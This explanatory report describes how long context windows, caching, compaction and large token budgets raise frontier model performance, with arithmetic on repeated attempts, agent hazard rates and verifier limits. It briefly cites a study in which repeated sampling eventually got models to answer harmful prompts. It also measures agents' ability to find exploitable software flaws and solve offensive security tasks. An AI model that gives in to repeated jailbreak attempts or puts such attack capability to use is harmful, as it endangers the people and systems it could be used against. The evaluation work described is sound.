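# Long context windows and longer run times as sources of capability gains in frontier AI models

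## What it means for a model to read more and run longer

A large language model is a computer program that produces text one piece, or token, at a time, based on the text before it. Its developer trains it on an enormous body of writing, which sets the model's weights, billions of numbers that then stay fixed. How well the same model does on a given problem still depends on how someone runs it, and two limits matter a great deal: how much text it can take into account at once, and how long it can work before it has to stop. The strongest models of late 2026, called frontier models, can take into account about a million tokens and work for days.

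Inference compute is the computation used to run a trained model, as distinct from the training compute that produced its weights. Researchers usually count it in tokens. Code is a natural place to study how extra inference compute affects performance, because investigating an unfamiliar program requires reading a lot of it and trying things out.

### Tokens, the window and the cost of attention

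A token is the unit of text that a model reads and writes, often a short word or part of one. Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, equates 200,000 tokens with about 500 pages, so a million tokens is roughly 2,500 pages. At about ten tokens per line, a million tokens is roughly 100,000 lines of code. That is enough for many programs, but far less than the Linux kernel, which has tens of millions of lines.

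The context window is the maximum number of tokens a model can take into account at once. Anthropic's *Context windows* compares it to working memory, as distinct from what the model learned in training. The window must hold the standing instructions, every earlier message, documents and images, descriptions of available tools, everything those tools return, and the model's answer, including any reasoning it writes out before answering. If the input alone is too long, the system rejects the request. On recent Claude models, an answer that reaches the limit partway through stops there.

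Longer text requires more computation as well as more space. Nearly all of these models are transformers, whose central operation is attention. For each token, the model computes how much weight to give each of the other tokens and mixes in information from them accordingly. Anthropic's *Effective context engineering for AI agents* describes this as n² pairs for n tokens. A window of 200,000 tokens has 40 billion pairs, and a window of a million, five times as long, has a trillion, or twenty-five times as many. A model that writes from left to right attends only to earlier tokens, which halves the number of pairs, but the number still grows with the square of the length. The rest of the computation grows in proportion to the length. At short lengths, the computation per token depends mainly on the size of the model, as Epoch AI's *Optimally Allocating Compute Between Inference and Training*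 notes, and attention accounts for most of it only when the text is long.

Price is a poor guide to how much computation a long prompt takes, because companies charge for length differently. OpenAI doubles the input price of any *GPT-6 Astra* prompt over 272,000 tokens, according to the model's developer page, while Anthropic bills most of its models at one rate regardless of prompt length.

A full window can also make a model less accurate. Anthropic's engineers report that models recall any given item less reliably as the window fills, an effect known as context rot. They say it appears in every model, though more gently in some, and that the decline is gradual rather than sudden. They attribute it to attention being spread over more pairs of tokens, and to training text containing many more short passages than long ones, which gives models less practice at connecting distant items. A model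 looking for a flaw in code can therefore miss the faulty line even when that line is in the window.

### One run on a code question

Most work on code now goes through an agent, a model that works in a loop, choosing an action, seeing the result and choosing again. The scaffold is the software around the model that gives it tools, manages its memory and runs the loop. *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes how this works in Codex, OpenAI's coding agent.

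Suppose a developer asks why a program that exports invoices loses the last rows of long files. The scaffold builds a prompt from the standing instructions, the list of tools, a note on the working directory and the question. The model's first reply is a request to search the code for the word "export". The scaffold runs the search, adds the results to the end of the prompt and sends the whole prompt back to the model. The model's next reply is a request to open a file, which contains a function that writes rows in batches. A mistake in the final batch looks likely, so the model writes a test that calls this function on 1,001 rows. The test passes, so the guess was wrong. The model then opens the routine that calls the function, finds that the routine closes the file too early, moves one line and runs the full export, which now includes all the rows. The model then writes a reply with no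 tool request, which ends the loop.

Without tools, the model would have had to answer from the question alone, and the batch function was a reasonable guess. The model corrected that guess using the result of a test it ran, which was in neither its weights nor the original prompt.

The agent also read very little of the program. In this approach, which Anthropic calls "just in time", the agent keeps file names and search queries and loads the contents only when it needs them. An agent can therefore work on a codebase many times larger than its window. But searching takes longer than having the material already loaded, and an agent that follows dead ends fills its window with irrelevant text.

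### How a run outgrows the window

Each time the loop goes round, the model receives the entire history again. This is why a run can use millions of tokens when the window holds far fewer. Say the opening prompt has 10,000 tokens and every step adds 2,000, counting both the model's output and the tool's result. With opening prompt *s*, *d* tokens added per step and *N* steps, the model reads

*N·s + d·N(N − 1)/2*

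tokens in all. After sixty steps the history is 130,000 tokens long, which fits into a window of 200,000. But the model has by then read 4.14 million tokens, and about 97 percent of them were text it had already read at an earlier step.

Caching is the remedy for the squared term, which Bolin himself raises as a problem. Each new prompt begins with an exact copy of the old one, so the provider can reuse the earlier computation, and the cost of running the model then grows linearly with the length of the run. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2* gives a price of $8 per million input tokens for the company's most capable generally available model, and $0.20 per million for tokens read from the cache. At those rates, the reading in the sixty-step run costs about $33 without a cache and under $2 with one, excluding output and any charge for storing the cache. A budget of millions of tokens can therefore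 be much less expensive than it sounds, and two runs with equal token counts can require very different amounts of computation.

Cached tokens still take up room in the window, so scaffolds also use compaction, which replaces the earlier part of a run with a summary. Codex compacts automatically once the history passes a set length. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, keeps design decisions, unresolved bugs and implementation details, drops repetitive tool output, and continues with the summary plus the five files it opened most recently. If a summary brings the invented run back to 20,000 tokens, the agent can take another 55 steps before it reaches 130,000 again, and it reads about 4 million more tokens in those steps. Twenty-five such cycles make a run of about 100 million tokens and nearly 1,400 steps.

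Researchers do run agents for that long. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues, 2026) comes mostly from researchers at the UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests models. It used token budgets of between 5 million and 100 million per run, depending on the task. A token budget caps the total tokens a model may read and write in one run. In the main experiments, compaction began at 130,000 tokens, about 65 percent of the smallest context window among the models tested.

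A summary loses details, and Anthropic's engineers warn that one that seemed trivial may turn out to be important later. Agents can also save space by writing notes to a file and reading them back after a compaction, or by handing a narrow question to a subagent, a second agent with an empty context window. The subagent may use tens of thousands of tokens and return a summary of one or two thousand.

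### What current models allow

By late 2026, context windows of a million tokens had become common. Anthropic's *Models overview* lists that size for all four of its latest models, including the small, cheap Claude Haiku 5.5. Older models still on the list, such as Claude Opus 4.1, have 200,000. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra has a window of 1,050,000 tokens. Its successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, released on November 17, has the same window, according to *GPT-6.2 Astra*, a listing in the software directory TrustList. At most 922,000 of those tokens can be input, and the other 128,000 are for the answer.

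| Model | Context window (tokens) | Longest single output (tokens) | Input price per million tokens | Higher price for long prompts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 1,000,000 | 128,000 | $8 | no |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 1,000,000 | 128,000 | $4 | no |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 1,000,000 | 128,000 | $2 | no |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 1,000,000 | 128,000 | from $0.10 | above 100,000 tokens |
| GPT-6 Astra | 1,050,000 | 128,000 | $10 | above 272,000 tokens |
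| GPT-6.2 Astra | 1,050,000 | 128,000 | $8 | above 272,000 tokens |

Run length has no such specification, since it depends on the scaffold and on how much the user will pay. Developers publish general descriptions instead. Anthropic says that in its own testing Fable 5.2 could carry on loosely defined engineering work for days and coordinate hundreds of subagents, sometimes more than a thousand. It says the earlier Fable 5 stays focused across millions of tokens. These claims come from the company selling the models, and they can't be converted into an amount of computation because "days" of running includes time spent waiting for tools.

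The two limits have very different ranges. The context window grew fivefold from the older Claude models to the newer ones. A budget of 100 million tokens is 500 times the size of the older window.

### Four ways to spend more inference compute

People use "more inference compute" for at least four different things.

The model can reason for longer before it gives one answer. Developers offer this as a setting, and OpenAI lists five levels of reasoning effort for GPT-6 Astra, from low to max. No new information arrives while the model reasons, so any gain has to come from better use of what is already in the window. In their main experiments, McFadyen and colleagues fixed reasoning at 16,000 tokens per call and varied other things.

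Or the agent can take more turns in a single run, as in the invoice example, where each turn may bring in a fact that changes what the agent does next. Researchers call this serial compute. Its weakness is that a mistaken belief adopted early stays in the history and can affect everything afterwards.

Parallel compute means starting several independent runs on the same task. The runs can't pass errors or discoveries to one another, and a final step has to choose between their results. A team of subagents combines serial and parallel work. The subagents run side by side but report to a lead agent that can redirect them, so they are not independent attempts at the task.

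Finally, a user can put more material into the window, such as a whole codebase instead of one file. Reading it takes more computation, even if the model answers immediately. The model may then be able to connect two distant pieces of code without first needing a sign that they are related.

The four interfere with each other. Reasoning takes up window space, and recent Claude models keep reasoning from earlier turns in the window by default, so an agent that thinks longer at each step may reach compaction sooner. A token budget caps everything together. An experiment that raises the budget from 1 million tokens to 10 million mostly gives agents more turns, so its result is not evidence about a window ten times as large.

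### What a security review asks of a reader

Security reviewers look for flaws that an attacker could use, and these often arise from the interaction of pieces of code that each look fine on their own. For example, one function might copy a block of data without checking the length it receives, while a function in another file that should have checked that length fails to do so on one path. To see the problem, a reviewer has to follow the data from where an outsider can supply it to where the program uses it, with both ends in view or in reliable notes. The reviewer can't find the flaw from a summary that records "the parser checks lengths" but omits the one exception.

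The reviewer also has to show that a suspected flaw is real, usually with an input or a test that makes the program crash, leak data or let in someone it should keep out. First attempts tend to fail for simple reasons, such as a malformed file that an earlier check rejects, and an agent with turns to spare can fix the input and try again. How easy the result is to confirm depends on the verifier, meaning anything that can check whether an answer is right, such as a test suite or a proof checker. For a memory error, running the program and watching it crash can be enough. A missing permission check is harder to confirm, because the code alone may not show who was meant to have access.

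False alarms are another problem. Suppose a program has 1,000 functions, five of them flawed. A reviewer that catches four of the five and wrongly flags 3 percent of the sound ones produces about 34 reports, of which about 30 are false. Someone has to check them all to find the four real flaws. Repeating the review and pooling the reports may catch the fifth flaw, but it also adds false alarms unless a verifier filters them out first.

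Many experiments avoid this difficulty by using capture-the-flag tasks, security exercises that an agent solves by retrieving a hidden string. McFadyen and colleagues use 71 of them. Unlike a reviewer of ordinary software, the agent knows that there is something to find, and retrieving the string proves that it has succeeded.

The same difference affects how to read pass@k, a common measure of the chance that at least one of k independent runs succeeds. If five agents attempt a task and one solves it, that counts as a success at k = 5. When a verifier can pick out the correct answer, pass@k measures how often a user could get one. Without a verifier, a person has to read all five answers without knowing which is right, and a high pass@k may be of little use. For this reason, Epoch AI's analysis separates repeated attempts where checking takes little effort from those where it takes a lot.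 Extra attempts can substitute for far more training when checking takes little effort.

Time horizon, the other common measure in this field, is the length of task at which a model succeeds with a stated probability, measured by how long the task takes a skilled person. A model with a 50 percent time horizon of four hours succeeds about half the time on tasks that take a skilled person four hours. The model itself may need ten minutes or two days for the same task, and its horizon can depend on how much time the evaluator allows.

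## Theory: why more attempts and more steps should raise success

A model's output is partly random, so the same agent can fail a task once and solve it on the next try. Suppose it solves a given task with probability *p* in one run. It fails with probability 1 − *p*, and if the runs are independent, all *k* of them fail with probability (1 − *p*)^*k*. The chance that at least one succeeds is therefore

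*pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^k*

If a single run succeeds with probability *p* = 0.05, ten independent runs give a 40 percent chance of at least one success, and a hundred give 99.4 percent. For small *p*, it takes about 0.7/*p* runs to reach a 50 percent chance, so a task with a tenth of the single-run success rate needs ten times as many runs.

Independence means only that luck in one run doesn't affect the others. But all the runs use the same weights, so if the model never learned to recognise a certain kind of flaw, *p* is close to zero for every run, and more runs barely help.

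### From one task to a whole benchmark

Take a benchmark of three tasks that an agent solves in a single run with probability 0.5, 0.05 and 0.005.

| Independent runs | Task with p = 0.5 | Task with p = 0.05 | Task with p = 0.005 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 5% | 0.5% | 19% |
| 10 | 99.9% | 40% | 5% | 48% |
| 100 | 100% | 99.4% | 39% | 80% |
| 1,000 | 100% | 100% | 99.3% | 99.8% |

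The chance of solving any one task saturates fairly quickly. Raising it from 10 to 90 percent takes about 22 times as many runs, whatever *p* is. The average across tasks rises for much longer, by about 30 percentage points for each of the first two tenfold increases in runs and 20 for the next, because each increase makes a harder task likely to be solved. It then flattens because no harder tasks remain. If the benchmark also had a task with *p* = 0, the average would level off at 75 percent.

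Putting the average success rate into the formula always overestimates success when tasks differ in difficulty, and *Test-Time Scaling Makes Overtraining Compute-Optimal* (2026) warns against it. An average rate of 18.5 percent would give 1 − (1 − 0.185)^10, or 87 percent after ten runs, when the true figure is 48 percent.

In *Large Language Monkeys*, Brown, Juravsky and colleagues (2024) drew up to 10,000 answers per problem on mathematics and coding tasks and measured coverage, the share of problems that at least one answer solved. Coverage often rose log-linearly with the number of answers over several orders of magnitude. On SWE-bench Lite, a set of real bug reports and feature requests from open-source projects, DeepSeek-Coder-V2-Instruct solved 15.9 percent with one attempt and 56 percent with 250, compared with 43 percent for the best single-attempt system of the time. But models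 from the small Pythia family solved none of the competitive programming problems with 10,000 attempts at each, so their *p* on those problems was zero or too small for that many attempts to help.

### Why the average follows a power law

On any single task, the failure rate (1 − *p*)^*k* falls exponentially with the number of runs, *k*. But the average failure rate across Brown and colleagues' tasks fell much more slowly, roughly as a power law, in proportion to *k*^−*b* for some constant *b*. *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?* (Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues, 2025) showed that this difference arises because the tasks vary in difficulty.

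The simplest case is a benchmark whose tasks have single-run success rates *p* spread evenly between 0 and 1. The average probability that all *k* runs fail is the integral of (1 − *p*)^*k* from 0 to 1, which is 1/(*k* + 1). Reducing this average to 1 percent therefore takes 99 runs, while a single task with *p* = 0.5 takes seven runs to reach the same level.

More generally, suppose that near zero the density of tasks with success rate *p* is proportional to *p*^(*b* − 1). A small *b* means that many tasks are nearly hopeless. Schaeffer and colleagues prove that the average failure rate after *k* runs then falls as *k*^−*b* for large *k*, and that, under mild conditions, only such a distribution produces this power law. The rate falls this way because the tasks still unsolved after *k* runs are mostly those with *p* below about 1/*k*, and the share of tasks that hard is proportional to *k*^−*b*.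 *More Bang for the Buck* (2026) reaches the same result with a short change of variables.

With *b* = 0.3, ten times as many runs only halve the failures. A power law with a small *b* can also look log-linear, because *k*^−*b* is close to 1 − *b* ln *k* until *k* gets large. Over that range, success rises by about the same amount with each tenfold increase in *k*.

Schaeffer and colleagues checked the theory on 128 mathematics problems and on 159 harmful prompts that researchers had tried repeatedly to get models to answer. Failure on each item fell exponentially with the number of attempts, as the formula requires. One model, Llama 3 8B Instruct, had broken the power law by answering the harmful prompts in fewer attempts than the other models. It had no tail of very hard prompts, since every prompt had worked within the allotted number of attempts. This exception is good evidence for the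 explanation, because under the theory the power law should disappear when that tail is missing.

It also makes the straight line less impressive. Schaeffer and colleagues suspect that such distributions are common partly because benchmark designers deliberately choose tasks with a range of difficulty. If so, the slope depends on the choice of tasks as well as on the model. The flaws in a real program may not have the same spread of difficulty, so a reviewer can't simply apply a benchmark's slope to them.

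### What one long run can do that many short ones can't

An agent in a single long run can use what it learned earlier in the run, whereas agents in independent runs each start from scratch. Suppose one of 100 functions contains a flaw. An agent that records which functions it has checked has a 50 percent chance of finding the flaw within 50 checks and is certain to find it within 100. If separate agents each check one function at random and share no notes, the chance that at least one finds the flaw is 39 percent with 50 agents and 63 percent with 100.

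Memory can also do harm. If the agent has a 20 percent chance of misreading the faulty function and crossing it off the list, a single long run can't have more than an 80 percent chance of success unless the agent rechecks functions it has crossed off. With fresh runs, the chance that at least one succeeds keeps rising, because each run is a new chance to read the function correctly.

Snell, Lee and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling LLM Test-Time Compute Optimally*, studied a version of this trade-off on competition mathematics, using a PaLM 2 model they had trained to revise its own answers. They sorted the questions into five difficulty levels by how often the model solved them. Repeated revision suited the easier questions, where a first answer was often nearly right. Harder questions benefited more from parallel attempts, which could try different approaches. Choosing the method by difficulty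 took about a quarter of the compute to match the standard approach of sampling many answers and keeping the highest-scoring one. On the hardest questions, extra compute hardly helped.

### The half-life of an agent

Long tasks also contain more opportunities to fail. If a task needs *N* steps, the agent gets each one right with probability *a*, and any mistake is fatal, it succeeds with probability *a*^*N*. Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, turn this around to get the longest task an agent can complete with success rate *s*:

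*N = ln(s) / ln(a)*

At 99 percent accuracy per step, a model's chance of completing a task falls below one half at 69 steps. Raising accuracy to 99.9 percent extends that to 693 steps. Because this gain of less than one percentage point makes tasks ten times longer feasible, Sinha and colleagues argue that short-task benchmarks can give a false impression of slowing progress.

Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, applied the same idea to time. The data came from METR, a research organisation that measures agents' time horizons, and covered 170 tasks, mostly in software and AI research. In Ord's model an agent has a constant hazard rate: for each minute that a skilled person would need, it has the same chance of failing, however far it has got. Success then halves with each fixed stretch of task length, just as a radioactive sample halves with each half-life.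 If *T*₅₀ is the 50 percent horizon, the chance of success on a task of length *t* is

*S(t) = (1/2)^(t / T₅₀)*

Doubling the length of a task squares the chance of success. Setting *S(t)* to 0.8 and taking logarithms gives the predicted ratio of the 80 percent horizon to the 50 percent horizon, *t*/*T*₅₀ = ln(0.8)/ln(0.5) = 0.322. As a rough check, three stretches at 80 percent each give 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.512, about one half. For Claude 3.7 Sonnet, METR measured horizons of 59 minutes at 50 percent and 15 minutes at 80 percent, a ratio of 0.25, which Ord considered close enough given the noise.

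Ord read the fit as indirect evidence that tasks consist of many necessary parts and that agents recover poorly from mistakes. If agents could never recover, a larger budget would help only those that would otherwise run out of steps. An agent that can notice a mistake and go back can also use the extra steps to correct it.

### Noticing and repairing mistakes

*Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) uses a simple model to show how much repairing errors could matter. A run is clean, contaminated by an error, or failed. In the paper's illustration, at each step a clean run becomes contaminated with probability 0.03, and a contaminated run fails with probability 0.05 unless the agent repairs it first. Without repair, the chance of avoiding failure drops below one half after about 44 steps. With the same error rate, that takes about 85 steps if the agent repairs contamination with probability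 0.1 per step, and about 270 if it does so with probability 0.5.

The first evidence that agents do recover seemed to come from METR's data. Hamilton (2026) fitted a Weibull curve, which extends the constant-hazard model with a shape parameter. A shape of 1 means that the hazard is constant, and a lower value means that it declines as the task goes on. Every model came out below 1, with recent ones between 0.6 and 0.9, and people at about 0.37. Ord, in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*, accepted the result in February 2026 and gave up the constant hazard. For an agent with a 50 percent horizon of four hours, the two models give:

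| | Constant hazard | Declining hazard (shape 0.6) |
|---|---|---|
| Task length at 80% success | 77 minutes | 36 minutes |
| Task length at 90% success | 36 minutes | 10 minutes |
| Task length at 99% success | 3.5 minutes | 12 seconds |
| Success on an 8-hour task | 25% | 35% |
| Success on a 16-hour task | 6% | 20% |

Compared with a constant hazard, a declining hazard implies higher success rates on very long tasks but shorter horizons at high reliability. The 99 percent estimates depend heavily on the choice of curve, however. METR's own curve fits the data about as well as the Weibull but, as Ord notes, gives a 99 percent horizon about 20 times longer.

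The same averaging that produced the power law creates a deeper problem, because it can make the hazard appear to fall with task length even when it is constant within every task. Suppose an agent has a half-life of one hour on half of all tasks and ten hours on the other half. It then solves 72 percent of one-hour tasks and 25 percent of ten-hour tasks, whereas a constant hazard matched to the one-hour result would predict only 4 percent at ten hours. The difference arises because the successes at ten hours come almost entirely from the easier tasks. Ord mentioned this possibility in a footnote to the original paper.

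Zhao (2026), in *Within-task hazards of AI agents*, proves more generally that, for horizon curves of the kind that METR and Hamilton fit, a constant or even rising hazard within each task can produce the same curve as a declining one. Repeated runs of the same task can help separate the explanations, because their outcomes should tend to agree if tasks differ a lot in difficulty. Zhao cites a finding that 83 percent of the sets of repeated runs in METR's data were all successes or all failures, compared with about 60 percent expected if runs were independent. Another 2026 analysis that Zhao discusses corrected for differences in task difficulty and found shape parameters above 1, which means that the hazard rises.

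Even that correction assumes that the start of a long task is as hard as a short task, but Zhao found that it can be harder. In a pilot experiment, the open model Qwen3-8B worked through chains of simple arithmetic. It got the first 24 steps right in 697 of 800 runs when the chain had 24 steps, but in only 573 of 800 when the same chain continued to 48. A follow-up traced most of the difference to the longer lists of numbers in the prompt. We therefore can't tell from horizon curves whether agents recover from their mistakes, and watching individual steps gives better evidence.

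That evidence is mostly discouraging. *Latent Failure, Distant Repair* (2026) examined six models that operate ordinary computer applications. Without a hint, they noticed their own hidden mistakes in only 20 to 38 percent of cases, and took 9 to 42 steps on average to do so. None recovered more than 25 steps after the mistake. *Locating Hidden Failures Makes Long-Horizon Agents More Reliable* (2026) also found that agents rarely detect or recover from a first mistake.

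Errors can also lead to more errors. Sinha and colleagues had models keep a running total of numbers and planted wrong totals in the record of earlier turns. The more errors the record contained, the more new ones the models made, and this was true of larger models too. Models that reason before answering did not show this effect. This is one reason to expect newer agents to make better use of long runs. When writing code, an agent can also catch a mistake by running a test, as in the invoice example.

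### Why the verifier matters

Without a verifier, pass@k can be far higher than the share of tasks on which a user gets the right answer. Brown and colleagues measured the gap with Llama-3-8B-Instruct on mathematics problems. As the number of samples rose from 100 to 10,000, pass@k increased from 82.9 to 98.44 percent. When they had to choose one answer per problem, by majority vote or with a model trained to score answers, the largest improvement in accuracy was from 40.50 to 41.41 percent. A majority vote can't pick out a correct answer that appears once in a thousand samples.

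A verifier that sometimes accepts wrong answers imposes a ceiling. Say an attempt is correct with probability *p*, and wrong but accepted with probability *f*. If the agent tries until the verifier accepts something, the accepted answer is correct with probability

*p / (p + f)*

This expression does not depend on the number of attempts. With *f* = 0.02, the accepted answer is right 96 percent of the time on the task with *p* = 0.5, 71 percent on the task with *p* = 0.05, and 20 percent on the task with *p* = 0.005. The average across the three tasks can't exceed 63 percent, even though pass@k approaches 100 percent as k grows. Answers accepted late are the least likely to be right, because mostly hard tasks remain by then.

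Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024), in *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling*, found this pattern in practice. They accepted any program that passed the tests supplied with a coding benchmark, then checked it against a much larger hidden set. Weaker models produced more programs that passed the supplied tests but failed the hidden ones. Some of these models could not have matched a single attempt by GPT-4o with any number of tries. When the penalty for a wrong program was four times the reward for a correct one, the best number of attempts was five or fewer for all four models they plotted. The study used simple exercises and 2024 models, but the ceiling on gains from repeated attempts applies to any verifier that accepts wrong answers.

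Code review without a verifier is worse still, because even sound code produces reports. Heelan (2025), in *How I used o3 to find CVE-2025-37899*, had OpenAI's o3 review about 3,300 lines of Linux kernel code 100 times. The code contained a flaw that Heelan already knew about. The model found it in 8 runs, reported a flaw that wasn't there in 28, and concluded in 66 that there was no bug. (The counts add up to 102.)

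At those rates, ten runs have a 57 percent chance of finding the flaw and produce about three false alarms. Fifty runs have a 98 percent chance and produce about four correct reports and 14 false alarms. More runs raise the chance that at least one report describes the flaw, but any given report has about a 22 percent chance of being correct, however many runs there are. If sound code draws false alarms at the same rate, ten runs on it have a 96 percent chance of producing at least one. A majority vote would not help, because two thirds of the runs reported no bug, and more runs would make that wrong answer more likely to win.

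With a test that filters out false reports, checking the 14 false alarms takes some computer time instead of a person's afternoon, and the 98 percent becomes usable.

### Straight lines on a logarithmic axis

When OpenAI introduced its reasoning model o1 in September 2024, it published a chart on which accuracy rose in a nearly straight line against the logarithm of inference compute. Ord's essay *Inference Scaling & the Log-x Chart* (Forethought, 2025) points out that such a line means compute must grow exponentially for accuracy to rise steadily. Brute force also scales this way, and Brown and colleagues' repeated sampling, a brute-force method, had already produced similar lines. Ord guessed that o1 was doing better than brute force, but the chart provided little evidence either way.

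OpenAI's o3, the successor to o1, scored up to 88 percent on the ARC-AGI puzzles, compared with 32 percent for o1. But o3's high-compute setting used more than 1,000 times as much inference compute as the cheapest o1 setting, at about $3,000 per puzzle, and OpenAI had not tested the two models at the same cost. OpenAI had also tuned o3 for these puzzles. Nobody outside the company could tell how much of the gain came from a better model and how much from more inference compute.

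Ord recommends comparing whole curves, with overlapping budgets for the models and separate curves for brute force and for people. If a curve moves to the left, the same results need a budget that is smaller by a constant factor. That is useful, but Ord would be more impressed by a curve that levels off higher or climbs more steeply. In a METR chart of machine-learning research tasks that Ord reproduces, people's scores rose more steeply with extra time than those of the language models then available.

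The arithmetic of repeated attempts supports this distinction. When every task is hard, doubling each *p* halves the number of runs needed, which shifts the curve left without changing its slope. Brown and colleagues found roughly this pattern when they compared models from the same family, whose curves had similar slopes but different starting points. The slope also depends on the mix of tasks, so a steeper curve is informative only when both systems have attempted the same tasks.

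A sharper test is to compare one longer run with repeated restarts on the same task. If an agent succeeds 10 percent of the time with some token budget, reaching 90 percent through independent restarts takes about 22 times that budget. An agent that reaches 90 percent in a single run with five times the budget has therefore gained more than restarts could have provided with the same number of tokens. If the single run needs 50 times the budget, restarting is the better choice, provided that a verifier can pick out the run that worked.

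## Controlled experiments that vary the token budget

Raising the token budget while keeping the model, scaffold and tasks fixed directly tests whether longer runs help. *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks*, from the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), reports a March 2026 experiment of this kind by AISI and the company Irregular. AISI gave agents up to 50 million tokens per run on some of its private security tasks, and Irregular gave them up to 1,000 turns on its own tasks. Both used compaction or something similar.

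Until then, extra budget had rarely changed results. Agents lost track of what they had done or failed to recover from setbacks, so more tokens mostly added cost. In the new tests, larger budgets substantially improved the results of models from before November 2025 and models released that month. The newer models gained more and made productive use of 10 to 50 times the usual budget. Agents solved about 8 percent of AISI's tasks only when the budget rose from 10 million to 50 million tokens, so an evaluator who stopped at 10 million would have recorded those tasks as beyond the agents' ability.

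Success rose by about the same amount with each doubling of the budget. As an illustration, AISI describes a model that succeeds 5 percent of the time with 2 million tokens and 30 percent with 50 million, a gain of between five and six percentage points per doubling. At that rate, gaining another 25 points would take 25 times as many tokens, or 1.25 billion.

AISI paid about $10 per run on average at the 50-million-token cap, and always less than $60. Irregular's averages ranged from under $1 on easy challenges to about $20 on most hard ones, with a few close to $100. Single runs are cheap, but repeating them is expensive. At $10 each, five runs on each of 71 tasks cost $3,550 per model.

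### What each success costs

Irregular proposes a measure called cost per success, the total cost of all attempts, including failures, divided by the number of successes. With a very small budget, nearly every run stops before it can finish, so the evaluator pays for many failures and gets few successes. A larger budget lets promising runs finish, and the cost per success falls. As the budget keeps growing, most of the runs still going have eventually made a fatal mistake or met a problem the model can't solve, so more tokens only prolong them and the cost per success rises again.

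This invented example has 100 runs at $0.20 per million tokens. For simplicity, every success comes just as the budget runs out, and runs stop once they succeed.

| Budget per run | Runs solved | Total cost | Cost per success |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 million tokens | 5 | $100 | $20.00 |
| 10 million tokens | 30 | $195 | $6.50 |
| 50 million tokens | 40 | $755 | $18.88 |

The last ten successes cost $56 each. AISI and Irregular also found that the cost per success fell and then rose on their difficult tasks. If success is log-linear in the token budget, the cost per success must eventually rise, because each doubling of the budget adds about as many new successes as the one before but costs nearly twice as much.

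For a single task with a verifier, the token cap with the lowest cost per success is also the best point at which to give up and start again, because an agent that restarts whenever it reaches a cap will spend, on average, that cap's cost per success before it first succeeds. An evaluator who wants to know what a well-funded attacker could do has to test higher caps, since some tasks can only be solved in longer runs.

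*Beyond Success Rate* (Kassianik, Nelson and Singer, 2026) tested DeepSeek v4 Flash under different spending caps on Cybench, a public set of 39 capture-the-flag challenges. Raising the cap from $0.80 to $2.10 per attempt increased the success rate from 76.1 to 86.4 percent and the cost per solved challenge from $1.03 to $1.45. By these figures, each additional solved challenge cost about $4.60, which is still very little compared with the cost of a security specialist's time.

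### Seven benchmarks under one protocol

In June 2026, McFadyen and colleagues asked whether the effect extends beyond security. Their main experiment used Claude Opus 4, 4.5 and 4.6 and GPT-5, 5.2 and 5.4, which were released between May 2025 and March 2026. All six models used the same simple scaffold.

Five benchmarks made up the main experiment. TerminalBench consists of command-line tasks, SWE-Bench Pro of changes to real software projects, FrontierMath of very hard mathematics problems, and Humanity's Last Exam of expert questions from many fields. HealthBench tests medical advice against rubrics that doctors wrote. The other two benchmarks were the 71 capture-the-flag tasks, with ten models, and a long simulated attack called The Last Ones, with five. For these two, the researchers reused results from AISI's earlier tests, including the March study, so the security curves do not independently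 confirm that study.

An agent could submit up to 999 answers in a run. In one condition, it learned only that its answer had been saved. In the other, it learned whether the answer was correct, and the run ended at the first correct one. In both conditions, if the run continued, the agent then received a prompt to refine its answer or try something substantially different. When an agent gave three equivalent answers in a row, a second model could end the run. Each agent ran five times per task in each condition.

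The researchers drew each curve from a single set of long runs. If a run first produced a correct answer after 6 million tokens, they counted it as a failure at a budget of 5 million and a success at 7 million. This method saves a lot of money, but it assumes that an agent would work the same way under a smaller cap. It also prevents the curve from falling, whatever the agent does after its first correct answer.

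The table gives the average gains from token budgets larger than other evaluators usually allow. Where those usual budgets vary, the baseline is the highest one. The last column gives the average gain per tenfold increase in budget.

| Benchmark | Tasks | Usual budget (tokens) | Tested budget (tokens) | Gain (points) | Gain per tenfold increase |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Humanity's Last Exam | 100 | 64,000 | 5 million | +11.9 | 6 |
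| FrontierMath | 12 | 1 million | 10 million | +11.7 | 12 |
| TerminalBench | 86 | up to 7.3 million | 10 million | +1.3 | 9 |
| SWE-Bench Pro | 100 | up to 16 million | 30 million | +0.3 | 1 |
| HealthBench | 100 | 16,000 | 10 million | +0.3 | 0.1 |

For the two largest gains, the variation was nearly as large as the average gain. TerminalBench's gain is small mainly because the budget grew by only about a third. Its gain per tenfold increase in budget is nearly as large as FrontierMath's, although such a small increase gives only a rough estimate. HealthBench is the clear case of a flat curve, with almost no gain from more than 600 times the usual budget.

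The curves are flat partly because agents often settled on an answer before running out of tokens, so a higher cap couldn't help them. Without feedback, between 92 and 100 percent of runs on every benchmark except TerminalBench ended because the agent kept repeating its answer. On TerminalBench, about a third ran out of tokens.

### Two figures for software

AISI's *More compute, more capability*, a later summary of this research, reports a gain of about 25 percent on TerminalBench and SWE-Bench Pro when the budget rises from 1 million to 10 million tokens. This is consistent with the gains of 1.3 and 0.3 points because the figures cover different ranges of the token budget.

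Published evaluations of TerminalBench allow from about 0.9 million to 7.3 million tokens, and those of SWE-Bench Pro from about 0.5 million to 16 million. These are estimates, because the benchmarks usually limit hours or turns rather than tokens. The small gains are measured from budgets at the top of these ranges, and the 25 percent figure from budgets near the bottom. For SWE-Bench Pro the two comparisons don't overlap, since the one behind the 25 percent figure stops at 10 million tokens and the other begins at 16 million.

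AISI does not specify whether the 25 percent is relative or in percentage points. Single runs eventually solved about two thirds of the tasks on both benchmarks, so a relative gain of 25 percent would be about 13 points. Either way, agents improve a good deal on software tasks between 1 million and 10 million tokens, and on SWE-Bench Pro they improve very little after 16 million.

### Security tasks and The Last Ones

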